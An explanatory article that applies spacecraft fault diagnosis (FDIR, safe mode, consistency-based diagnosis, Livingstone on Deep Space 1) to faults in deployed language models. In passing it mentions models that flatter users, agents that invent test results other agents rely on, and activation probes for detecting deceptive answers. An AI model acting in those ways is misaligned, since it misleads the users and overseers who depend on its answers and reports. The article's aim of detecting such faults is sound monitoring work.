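# Diagnosing faults inside deployed AI models with methods from spacecraft health management

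## What a fault is on a spacecraft and in a language model

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a system misbehaves and which part of it is responsible. Engineers do this for aircraft, power grids and factories, but spacecraft are among the hardest cases because engineers can almost never touch them after launch. Spacecraft designers have therefore spent decades on software that detects trouble on board, narrows down its source and keeps the craft running until people on the ground can work on it. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, have a related problem. If a deployed model starts giving strange or harmful answers, its operator has to find out whether a chip, a piece of software or the training is to blame. Only some of the spacecraft methods help with that, and which ones depends on what has gone wrong.

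### Fault, symptom and failure

On November 14, 2026, a ground antenna in Canberra picked up the space probe Voyager 1's carrier, the radio wave that normally transmits its readings, but the wave contained no readings. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reported that both science and engineering data had stopped.

The empty carrier is a symptom, an observation that departs from what engineers expected. The fault is the underlying cause, in a part or a design, which NASA was still trying to diagnose on November 27, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. The failure is that the probe stopped doing its job of delivering data. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for the agency's engineers, defines failure as "unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a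 fault as a cause that explains it.

Many different faults can produce the same symptom. Voyager 1 had also sent an empty carrier in 2023. Engineers traced that outage to an onboard computer and needed until June 2024 to restore normal operations, but the same computer need not be at fault this time. They could still rule out some faults immediately. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that the antenna and transmitter must work for the carrier to reach Earth, and the probe must still point at the planet, so the computer that controls its orientation must work too. Consistency-based diagnosis formalizes this kind of elimination. Elimination often leaves more than one possible fault, and NASA's handbook calls the parts that the available data cannot tell apart an ambiguity group. Diagnosability concerns how small those groups can get.

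Definitions differ somewhat between fields. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from IFAC, the international federation of control engineers, reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of function, so an outage that engineers later repair would not count. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds a step between fault and failure called an error, which is a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the system's external behavior. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error and active once it does. That distinction is useful for AI models, where a fault can stay dormant through millions of conversations and become active on one unusual kind of request.

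What counts as the fault also depends on how far back one traces the causes. NASA's handbook gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. The shuttle broke up because overheating had weakened a wing. The wing overheated because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in it. The tank's designers, in turn, had to explain why the foam came loose.

### Detection, isolation and recovery

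Spacecraft engineers use the term FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery) for noticing a fault, finding the part responsible, and restoring safe operation. For example, Open Source Space Foundation's *ModeManager Safe Mode Finite State Machine* documents satellite flight software that reads the battery voltage once a second. After ten consecutive readings below 6.7 volts, the software switches off eight electrical loads and puts the satellite into a protected state. Any reading at or above 6.7 volts resets the count to zero.

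The threshold and the false-alarm filter described so far only detect faults. The filter takes little computation and can greatly reduce false alarms. If sensor noise alone pushed one reading in ten below the limit, each independently of the others, the chance that ten given readings in a row would all be low would be about one in ten billion. The true gain is smaller because real disturbances can affect several readings together: a heater that draws current for eight seconds spoils eight readings. The filter also delays the response. NASA's handbook tells designers to add up every delay, from the sensor through the counter to the response, and compare the total with the time left before the damage is irreversible. It also warns that a smaller fault can sometimes do more harm than a larger one. A large propellant leak is easy to detect, while a small one may drain more of the tank before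 a badly designed monitor detects it.

A fixed limit does not change with circumstances. A nominal model, which describes the system working as intended, might predict 7.9 volts for a battery in full sunlight. If the sensor then reads 7.0 volts, the reading passes the 6.7-volt test but is 0.9 volts below the prediction. This difference, called the residual, is suspicious. The European Space Agency's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* lists limit checks among the conventional methods and describes software that adds simulations of the spacecraft to compute such expected values.

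Neither test isolates the fault. A low battery may mean a worn cell, a short circuit, an instrument left on, or too little sunlight. TESS, a NASA satellite that searches for planets around other stars, ran low on power in January 2026. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates*, the operations team traced this symptom to a fault in the pointing of the solar panels. The panels had not rotated to stay on the Sun when the satellite turned toward a new target, and the batteries had slowly drained.

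Recovery can be automatic if the software can measure and reverse the problem. In the open-source example, the satellite resumes normal operation once the voltage has stayed above 8.0 volts for ten seconds. The gap between 6.7 and 8.0 volts keeps a satellite with a marginal battery from switching repeatedly between its protected state and normal operation. After a reboot with an unknown cause, however, the same software holds the satellite in its protected state until a command arrives from the ground.

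The order of the letters in FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery) is a little misleading, because TESS protected itself before people isolated the fault. According to NASA's handbook, spacecraft frequently respond without an identified cause, and it is often enough to take the suspect component out of use without learning how it broke.

### Safe mode

The protected state is called safe mode. It is a minimal, well-tested state that a spacecraft enters when something is wrong, to wait for people to diagnose the problem. It is useful because the spacecraft can enter it without a diagnosis. Juno, a probe in orbit around Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on April 4, 2025, during a single close pass. *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), from JPL, which manages the mission for NASA, reports that each time Juno rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential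 functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. Early signs pointed to the planet's radiation belts as the cause, but Juno would have responded the same way to some other cause.

A spacecraft far from Earth needs onboard fault management because a problem such as a draining battery may disable it before people on the ground can respond. They can do most of the fault management for a satellite near Earth, since they can communicate with it often and almost without delay. A signal now takes 24 hours to reach Voyager 1, and the reply takes another 24. "It takes two days to diagnose anything," project manager Suzanne Dodd says in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026).

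Spacecraft designers have therefore long left diagnosis to people and used onboard software to keep the craft safe. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of design practice from the Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini missions, puts a response on board only if ground control cannot practically provide it or if the craft needs it within two weeks. After a fault, the software must hold the craft in a safe state, able to receive commands, typically for two weeks. The document also requires that a fault response triggered by a false alarm not endanger the craft. It relaxes that rule for critical events such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet. The software has to finish such a maneuver, because a probe that stops to protect itself may fly past its destination.

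Even a harmless response to a fault takes time away from the mission. In January, TESS was out of operation for about 2.8 days of a one-week observation of comet 3I/ATLAS, according to NASA's *TESS special observation of interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS update*.

### What an operator can observe in a language model

Spacecraft engineers work from telemetry, the measurements that a system reports about itself. The operator of a language model has several streams of data that could serve the same purpose. The simplest are the inputs that users and other programs send to the model and the outputs it returns. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can reveal an error that doesn't appear in the final answer, but they are not a full record, because a model can do part of the work without putting it into words. Models that act as agents also make tool calls,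 which are requests to run a program, search the web or send an email. Tool calls resemble the command log of a spacecraft, and an operator can check them against fixed rules.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called activations. The weights, billions of numbers fixed by training, determine how each layer turns one list into the next. In a model with 60 layers and 8,000 activations per layer, a single token produces 480,000 activations and a thousand-token answer produces 480 million.

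An engineer who puts a voltage sensor on a battery knows what the sensor measures but has to worry about its accuracy, since according to NASA's handbook no instrument ever directly gives the true state of the craft. The operator of a language model can copy all of its activations exactly, but nobody knows what most of them measure.

Researchers can read a property from a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect that property. They collect examples with and without the property, such as deceptive and honest answers, and record the activations *a* at some layer. In the simplest version, they then fit a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is high for one group and low for the other. Running a probe takes very little compute compared with running the model. However, a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which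 may not be the intended property. If only the deceptive answers in the training set concern money, the probe may detect talk about money instead of deception.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

A probe, like a voltage monitor, needs a threshold. The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that raise one. Suppose three faulty answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags two of the faulty answers and one of the normal ones. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but also loses one of the two detections.

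Researchers often want a single measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random normal one. The seven answers above make twelve pairs of one faulty and one normal answer. The faulty answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

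AUROC doesn't account for how rare faults are, and in deployment their rarity can determine whether a detector is usable. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and a hundred of them are faulty, a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate finds 90 of the hundred. Most researchers would be pleased with those rates, but the detector also flags 9,999 normal conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real.

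### Three kinds of AI fault

In a **serving fault**, the hardware or software that runs the model does not compute what the weights specify. For example, a chip may return wrong results for certain calculations, or an update to the serving software may introduce a bug in how the system picks the next token. Of all AI faults, this is the most like a broken part on a spacecraft. The operator can run the same input through the same weights on a machine known to be good, which gives a correct result to compare with, although rounding differences and the deliberate randomness in how chatbots choose words make the comparison less exact.

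In a **training fault**, the model's weights produce the unwanted behavior. The hardware and software work correctly, but the model still flatters its users or helps with something it should refuse. A second copy of the model can't serve as a check because it has the same weights and therefore the same tendency. Spacecraft engineers call this kind of problem a design fault, and their standard tools are weak against it. NASA's handbook notes that identical backup units cannot protect against a flaw they all share. To keep the software simple, JPL usually does not require onboard fault protection to cover design errors. This leaves a large gap, since the handbook estimates that human faults, which include mistakes in design and operation, account for some 80 to 90 percent of system failures.

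In a **system fault**, one module or agent among several goes wrong and the others act on its output. For example, the camera module of a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian, or one agent in a team might invent a test result that the next agent relies on. Engineers can inspect the signals that pass between modules, much as they can between the subsystems of a spacecraft, and can check whether modules that observe the same scene produce conflicting outputs.

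The boundaries depend on the observer, as they did for Columbia. A company that runs a team of agents classifies the invented test result as a system fault in one agent, while the developer of the model behind that agent may classify it as a training fault.

Whether a method from spacecraft diagnosis carries over to one of these faults depends on what the method requires. Detection requires an expectation to compare with the observations, and safe mode requires a fallback that is known to be safe. Isolation requires more, because engineers need a list of parts and a description of what each one does when it works. They can write such a list for a serving system, and at least a rough one for a team of agents. Nobody has one for the inside of a large language model, where training adjusted billions of weights together and no engineer assigned any of them a function.

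## Consistency-based diagnosis worked on a five-part circuit

An engineer who has a list of parts and a description of how each one works can often locate a fault without knowing how the parts tend to break. Two papers in the same 1987 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* explained how. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the definitions in formal logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) introduced a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), which also chooses what to measure next. The two papers reached the central result independently and work through the same small circuit.

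### System description, components and observations

Reiter starts from a finite list of components, the parts that might fail. The system description is a set of logical sentences about how the parts are connected and how each behaves when it works. The observations are also logical sentences, and they record measured values.

The sentences about behavior are conditional. For a multiplier *m*, the description contains

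¬AB(*m*) → out(*m*) = in1(*m*) × in2(*m*)

AB(*m*) stands for "*m* is abnormal" and ¬ for "not", so the sentence means that if *m* is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs. The sentence doesn't restrict the output of a broken multiplier, which may be anything, including the right answer. Engineers therefore don't have to list the ways a part can break. This is a large part of the method's appeal for AI systems, because nobody can list the ways a model might misbehave.

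To detect a fault, one assumes that every part is normal and checks whether this is consistent with the system description and the observations. If it isn't, something is broken. A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be normal, given the observations. A diagnosis, in Reiter's sense, is a minimal set of parts that removes the contradiction when one assumes that they are abnormal and everything else is normal. Minimal means that no smaller set inside it would also remove the contradiction. The same observations can therefore have both a one-part and a two-part diagnosis, as long as the pair doesn't contain the single part.

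Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict, and it is minimal if dropping any member would leave some conflict without one.

### Two conflicts and four diagnoses

The circuit has three multipliers and two adders. M1 computes 3×2, while M2 and M3 each compute 2×3. Adder A1 adds M1's and M2's outputs, and adder A2 adds M2's and M3's. Each product should be 6 and each sum 12, but A1 outputs 10, while A2 outputs 12. Nobody has measured the three products yet.

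If M1, M2 and A1 all work, M1 and M2 each output 6 and A1 outputs 12. A1's measured output is 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

Another conflict depends on the reading that looks correct. If A1, A2, M1 and M3 work, then M1 outputs 6 and, since A1's sum is 10, M2 must have output 4, whether or not M2 is faulty. M3 outputs 6, so A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10. A2's output reads 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict. This derivation works backward through A1, from its sum to one of its inputs. Signals don't flow that way in a real adder, but the adder's equation can be solved for an input as well as for the sum.

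A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so {A1} and {M1} are diagnoses. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it must be paired with a component from the other conflict, which gives {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. The pair {M2, A1} isn't minimal because A1 alone hits both conflicts. In the {M2, M3} diagnosis, M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, M3 outputs 8 instead of 6, and the two errors cancel at A2.

Each of the five parts is either working or broken, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings rule out only five, including "nothing is broken" and "only M2 is broken". In each of the other 27, the broken parts include every part in at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so a program can store those four sets instead of 27.

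Each diagnosis implies particular values at the points that nobody has measured:

| Diagnosis | M1's output | M2's output | M3's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 |

If an engineer measures M1's output and gets 4, {M1} is the only diagnosis left. A reading of 6 rules out {M1} and leaves the other three. A reading of 5 rules out all four, and three larger sets replace them: {A1, M1}, {M1, M2, M3} and {M1, M2, A2}. If the engineer measured M2's output instead and got 5, four larger sets would replace the original four, so a measurement doesn't always shorten the list. Reiter showed that when every diagnosis predicts either the measured result or its opposite, any new diagnosis is a refuted one with more parts added. So if only one part is broken, such a measurement can't add suspects to the list.

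### How the General Diagnostic Engine picks a measurement

GDE also needs the probability that each part fails. In the paper's example, each part fails independently with a probability of 1 percent, so before any readings, a particular pair of faults is about a hundred times less likely than a particular single fault. After the readings of 10 and 12, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of 0.478, and all other combinations together have a probability of about 0.04.

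The program measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of combination *i*. With two equally likely candidates *H* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and with one certain candidate it is 0. For each point in the circuit, GDE considers the values it might find there, computes the entropy that each value would leave, and averages these entropies, weighted by how likely each value is. It prefers the point with the lowest average. Looking ahead over whole sequences of measurements would be better in principle, but de Kleer and Williams judged the computation prohibitive.

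GDE gives each measurement a score, where 0 is ideal and 1 means the measurement is expected to yield no information. M1's output scores 0.28, M2's 0.94 and M3's 0.97. M1's score is much lower because, as the table shows, the two leading suspects, {A1} and {M1}, predict different values for M1's output but the same values for the other two. An exactly even split between two suspects would score 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, close to M1's score.

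The reading at M1 was 6, which raised the probability of {A1} to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop once a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and that the threshold should be higher if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. An engineer who stopped at 0.9 here would have replaced a healthy adder, because the circuit had been set up with two faults: M2's product was 2 too low and A2's sum was 2 too high. Measuring M2's output gave 4, so M2 had to be broken, and a reading of 6 at M3 then raised {M2, A2} to 0.970. The earlier figure of 0.942 for {A1} was correct under GDE's assumption that parts fail independently, which makes double faults rare. It would be much too high for a system in which one cause tends to damage several parts.

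GDE also assumes that a part's behavior doesn't change over time, which excludes intermittent faults. It allows for dormant faults, so a correct reading alone never proves that a part is healthy. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026) relax the assumption about time in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*. They attach the diagnosis to a monitor that continuously checks a running system, and let a diagnosis specify which parts were faulty and when. They have tried a prototype on two standard benchmark circuits.

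### The cost of the search

With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ combinations of working and faulty parts, so 40 parts give about a trillion. Conflicts save a program from testing most of them, but the problem is still hard in the worst case. *Model-Based Diagnosis* (Mozetič, 1992) reports that finding all minimal diagnoses is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time on the hardest cases. It also reports that even finding the next diagnosis, given some already found, is intractable in general.

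Knowing how parts break doesn't remove the problem. A strong fault model lists every way a part can fail, such as an output stuck at zero. This can eliminate some diagnoses. If a broken multiplier could only output 0, {M1} would be impossible in the circuit above, because A1 would then output 6. But Mozetič notes that with such a model, even deciding whether any diagnosis exists is NP-complete.

Practical programs avoid the worst case by not computing every diagnosis. Reiter's algorithm grows a tree of partial hitting sets and finds the smallest diagnoses first, so an engineer who considers triple faults too unlikely can stop it at pairs. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected an error that could make the published version miss some diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams found that the work typically grew with the square or cube of the number of parts, since one, two or three broken parts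 can usually explain a symptom. Livingstone, the program that NASA flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999, searched for the most likely diagnoses first.

GDE is also efficient because circuit designers limit how parts interact, so a typical prediction depends on a few neighboring parts and the conflicts stay small. This matters for the comparison with neural networks because if every prediction depended on every part, the conflicts would be as large as the system.

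### When the weights are the system description

The theory fits a serving fault in a language model well. The components are the layers as the chips execute them, and the system description is the model's architecture and weights, which specify exactly what each layer should compute. The operator can record the activations between layers, so each layer's input and output are known. If a chip miscalculates layer 20, the recorded output differs from the output calculated from the weights and the recorded input by more than rounding can explain, and {layer 20} is a conflict with one member. The operator starts with more information than the engineer had with the circuit, who could not see the three products without further measurements.

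The same description cannot reveal a fault caused by training. Suppose a model praises a hopeless business plan because training has made it flatter its users, and the hardware correctly executed the forward pass (the calculation from input to output). The output is then exactly what the weights produce for that input. The description, the observations and the assumption that every layer is normal are therefore consistent, and Reiter proved that in this case the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no part is broken. The same is true of any other correctly computed output, however harmful, including instructions for building a weapon.

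A design error in the circuit has the same effect. Suppose the designer had mistakenly specified that M2 should compute 2×2. Both adders would then output 10. An engineer who took the system description from that design would predict those outputs, find no contradiction and declare the circuit healthy, although the customer needed 12.

De Kleer and Williams stated this limit explicitly. In their account, a troubleshooter assumes that the model of the device is correct and attributes every discrepancy to a broken part. Scientists forming a theory instead presume that nature is correct, so they attribute discrepancies to the model. A training fault produces neither kind of discrepancy, because the network behaves exactly as its weights specify. Both the network and its weights differ from what the developer wanted, but the weights contain no record of what that was.

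Diagnosis of a training fault therefore needs a separate description of intended behavior. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) adds an outside expectation to a small example, a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs that returns 0 for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0. Bertossi assumes that the classifier works. As the argument above predicts, its description alone gives little to reason from, and a contradiction appears only when Bertossi adds a sentence requiring the output to be 1. Because the classifier is assumed to work, the diagnosis must involve the inputs, and changing the second input from 0 to 1 restores consistency. For a bank's loan classifier, this would identify an answer on the form that led to a rejection. That explanation is useful, but it doesn't show whether the rejection was wrong or which part of the classifier to repair.

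One could instead keep the inputs fixed and treat the layers as possibly faulty. Suppose the operator of a 60-layer model requires an honest verdict on the business plan instead of the flattering one. That requirement contradicts the assumption that all 60 layers compute what their weights prescribe. But a layer that is presumed abnormal may output anything, and for many of the layers there is probably some output that would lead the later layers to the honest verdict. Each of those layers is a diagnosis by itself, so the method detects the fault without locating it. Recording the activations makes this worse in a way, because they agree with the weights at every layer. The method then identifies the last layer as faulty for every bad answer the model gives.

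In the circuit, measuring M1 was informative because the engineer knew its output should be 6. Nobody knows what layer 30 of an AI model should output when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A requirement on the final answer can help detect a fault, and such requirements are sometimes easy to write. For example, an agent must not delete files outside its own folder, or a sum must be correct. Isolating the fault would take similar requirements for the model's internal parts.

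### Layers, heads and features as components

It isn't obvious what those parts would be. Layers are easy to list, but each one contributes to almost everything the model does, so knowing that layer 30 is faulty would be of little help. Within the layers are attention heads, which move information between tokens. A model with 60 layers and 64 heads per layer has 3,840 heads and about 7.4 million pairs of heads that could be faulty. That number is manageable if each conflict involves few heads. But some heads have several uses and many have none that anyone has identified, so for most of them nobody can complete the rule "if this head is not abnormal, then...".

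Learned features are the closest thing in a model to parts with a meaning. They are patterns in the activations that researchers extract, usually with a second trained network, and label by looking at the texts in which they occur. A feature might respond to praise or to computer code. Reiter's theory requires a complete list of components, fixed in advance, but the list of features depends on how the researchers trained the second network and doesn't account for all of the activations. Reiter noted that his theory can't handle a bridge fault, an accidental connection between two wires in a circuit, because the bridge is not on the list of components. For the same reason, a diagnosis based on features would miss a harmful tendency that lies partly outside the extracted ones.

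A transformer, the design behind most large language models, is also hard to separate into independent parts. Each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers read, so parts routinely interact, whereas circuit designers try to limit interactions. Training also adjusted all the weights together, so there is no basis for giving each head its own independent probability of failure, which GDE needs to rank diagnoses. And when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

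The method could still work for AI systems at a coarser level, where the constituents are an agent's steps. De Kleer and Williams define a constituent broadly enough to include processes and the steps of a logical inference. An AI agent's step, such as running a test or summarizing a file, has a readable input and output, and an engineer can often write down what a correct result would be. Researchers have already applied hitting sets to records of agents' steps.

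### Language models as authors of diagnostic models

Even for ordinary machinery, somebody has to write the system description, and critics of model-based diagnosis often object that this takes too much expert labor. Language models might reduce that work. In 2024 one group had a language model read the piping diagram of a water-tank system, list its sensors, write the equations for its tanks, pumps and valves, and convert them into input for a standard diagnosis program.

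In *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (2025), Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the equations of 23 circuits and asked them to find the possible consistency tests, then the conflicts, then the minimal diagnoses. A consistency test is a set of equations with exactly one more equation than unknowns, so the extra equation serves as a check. The circuit with three multipliers and two adders allows three tests: {M1, M2, A1}, {M2, M3, A2} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}. With readings of 10 and 12, {M2, M3, A2} passes and the other two fail, which gives the two conflicts derived above. The prompts included this circuit as a worked example.

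The largest test circuits had 15 parts and up to 165 minimal diagnoses for a single set of readings. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported sets that are correct with the share of correct sets that the model reported, and has a maximum of 1. o3-mini averaged 0.92 on conflicts and 0.78 on diagnoses. Its scores varied widely between runs and circuits, and its diagnoses got worse as the circuits grew. The models did poorly on readings that contained no contradiction, where any conflict they report is a false alarm. These scores overstate how well the whole process works, because the researchers supplied correct inputs at each step, so errors could not accumulate.

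Sztyber-Betley and colleagues concluded that language models could not replace conventional diagnosis algorithms. Today's models are far stronger than the ones they tested, but there is little reason to use one to compute conflicts and hitting sets. Conventional software does this exactly once the equations have been written, which is the laborious part.

Related work on that part starts from technical documentation. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports that a language model extracted a system's logical gates and success conditions with more than 90 percent accuracy over five runs, and identified its top-level goals perfectly. For diagnosis, 90 percent per item may not be enough. If a description has twenty gates and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are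 right is about 12 percent. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) notes that the structure of such a model determines whether the diagnostic reasoning is valid. Because of a wrong gate, the diagnosis can rule out a broken part or implicate a working one, so an engineer still has to check the draft, though checking it may take much less work than writing it.

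## Livingstone on Deep Space 1, 1999

The circuit of multipliers and adders has fixed inputs and receives no commands. On a spacecraft, commands regularly open valves and switch instruments on and off, so a reading that is normal now can be a symptom an hour later. In *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Williams and Nayak (1996) extended consistency-based diagnosis to such machines with a program called Livingstone. Williams had also co-written GDE. In May 1999 Livingstone ran on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that tested new technologies, including an ion engine.

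### Components with modes

Livingstone models each component as a state machine. The component is always in one of a few modes, some nominal and some faulty, and it changes mode when it receives a command or breaks. Williams and Nayak give the example of a valve driver, the electronics that operate a valve. Its modes are on, off, resettable and failed. It passes an "open" command to the valve while it is on, but passes nothing while it is off. A reset command returns it from the resettable mode to on. It can enter the failed mode at any time, and no command can bring it out of that mode.

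Unlike GDE, Livingstone can use descriptions of particular failures, such as a switch that is stuck on. Most components in the version that flew also had an "unknown" mode that allowed any behavior. This mode let the program report that a part had failed in a way no engineer had described, although it couldn't predict what the part would do next.

The models contain almost no numbers. Separate programs called monitors convert each sensor reading into a category such as low, nominal or high. If a switch should be off and the sensor measures 0.3 amps, the monitors report to Livingstone only that the current isn't zero. Engineers can write such models early, before they know the exact properties of the hardware, and small design changes don't invalidate them. However, Livingstone can't detect a slow drift within the nominal category.

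### Finding the likeliest failure and the cheapest repair

Livingstone's first task is mode identification, which means working out what mode every component is in. It starts from the states that were possible before the latest command, applies every transition the components could have made, and discards the results that contradict the model or the new readings:

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = (⋃ τ(*S*ᵢ ∩ *C*ᵢ)) ∩ Σ ∩ *O*ᵢ₊₁

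Here *S*ᵢ is the set of possible states at step *i*, *C*ᵢ contains the states that match the commands sent, and the union runs over all transitions τ. Σ contains the states that the model allows, and *O*ᵢ₊₁ those that match the new readings. There are far too many states to list, so the program keeps only the likeliest transitions. It ranks them by Bayes' rule:

*p*(τ | *O*) ∝ *p*(*O* | τ) *p*(τ)

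The last factor is the prior probability of the transition. *p*(*O* | τ) is 0 if the transition contradicts the readings and 1 if it guarantees them. Williams and Nayak wrote that estimating *p*(*O* | τ) for cases in between needed more research.

Suppose the spacecraft has commanded a switch to turn off, but the current sensor still shows a current. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a switch sticks once in 1,000 commands, a sensor is broken once in 10,000, and a broken sensor is equally likely to give either reading. A stuck switch guarantees the current, so its weight is 0.001. A broken sensor has a weight of 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005, so the stuck switch is twenty times more likely. If a second sensor shows the switch in the off position, the ranking reverses. A stuck switch would now explain the readings only if the position sensor were also broken, and a broken current sensor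 alone is about a thousand times more likely than those two faults together.

The program finds these explanations by a conflict-directed search. It first tests the most likely combination of modes, usually the one in which everything works. If that contradicts the readings, the program extracts a conflict and skips every other combination that contains it. Williams and Nayak tested this on a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe. The simulated craft had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allowed up to 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone tested between 4 and 16 of them and took at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. It was usually left with two explanations, because the craft had too few sensors to tell them apart.

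The second task, mode reconfiguration, uses the same model and search to find the command that restores a goal with the least use of resources. On the Cassini-like craft, the goal might be thrust from either of two engines. Some valves leading to the engines are latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and others are pyro valves, which an explosive charge opens or closes only once. If the left engine overheats, the best response is to fire the two pyro valves on the way to the right engine, open the remaining latch valves there, and save the other pyro valves for later.

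Livingstone was fast partly because it considered only the current state and the next one. If it dropped an unlikely explanation that later turned out to be true, it had no good way to return to that explanation. Its successor, Livingstone 2, addressed this weakness.

### The Remote Agent

On Deep Space 1, Livingstone was part of the Remote Agent, a program that could operate the probe from a short list of goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the parts worked together. People on the ground sent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. A planner took 50 to 90 minutes to convert these into a schedule. A second program, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them to the probe's ordinary flight software. Livingstone received a copy of each command along with the monitors' readings, and reported each component's mode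 to the executive.

If a component failed, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone and continued with the plan. If no repair worked, it dropped the plan, put the craft into a standby mode and requested a new schedule from the planner that allowed for the broken part. In a conventional safe mode, the craft would have waited for people to do this.

The model that flew had 57 components, including 12 power switches, 12 sensors that reported the switches' positions, and eight thrusters with their valves. The team modeled only what the experiment needed. The model had no failure modes for three power buses because the engineers considered a bus failure too unlikely and too destructive to be worth diagnosing.

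The ordinary fault protection stayed in place beneath the Remote Agent. Its alarm thresholds were slightly less sensitive than the agent's, so the agent had the first chance to deal with a problem. If the agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and respond instead. Both fault protection and ground controllers could disable the agent with a single command, and this didn't depend on any part of the agent working correctly.

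### Four simulated failures

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, lists the project's formal objectives for each program. The planner had to make plans on board, reject goals it could not achieve and replan after a failure. The executive had to carry out plans and recognize when one had failed. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked, to detect, isolate and recover from failures, and to accept corrections from the ground. The team couldn't be sure that anything would fail during the experiment, so it simulated failures by feeding the agent false monitor readings.

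JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists four simulated faults. In one, on May 17, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The agent tried several times to turn it off, then treated the fault as permanent, and the planner produced a schedule in which the camera kept drawing power. Because the switch always appeared stuck, the simulation also ensured that the agent never turned the camera off, which the project wanted to avoid because it was worried about the camera's temperature.

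The other three came on May 21. An electronics unit stopped communicating, and the agent restored it with a reset. Then a sensor gave a false reading, and the agent correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it measured. It could do this because the engineers had listed sensors among the components that might fail, as in the two-sensor example above.

The last failure was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone had no direct reading of the valve's position, so it used an error in the craft's orientation and a simple model of which way each thruster pushes to narrow the fault to two valves. It couldn't tell which of the two was stuck, but it didn't need to know that to choose a repair, because switching to a control mode that used neither valve would work whichever one was stuck.

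### The deadlock

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday, May 17. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The probe was in good condition and the agent was still running, but its executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

The executive ran many threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them had to exchange signals. Before going to sleep to wait for a signal, a thread compared the number of signals so far with the number it had last seen, and stayed awake if the number had gone up. But the other thread could run between the comparison and the sleep. In flight, a signal arrived in that gap, after the thread had found nothing new, so the thread went to sleep and missed it. The other thread then waited for an answer, leaving the two in a deadlock, where neither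 could wake the other. Programmers can prevent this deadlock by making the comparison and the wait a critical section, a piece of code that other threads can't interrupt.

The gap was so short that the deadlock had never occurred on the ground. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times before the flight.

The deadlock was also supposed to be impossible. In Bell's interview *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret recalls designing the executive's programming language to rule out such errors, and says the team had a formal proof that it did. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs, but a colleague who couldn't get a piece of code to work that way had called a lower-level function. Garret takes the blame for never explaining that this was forbidden.

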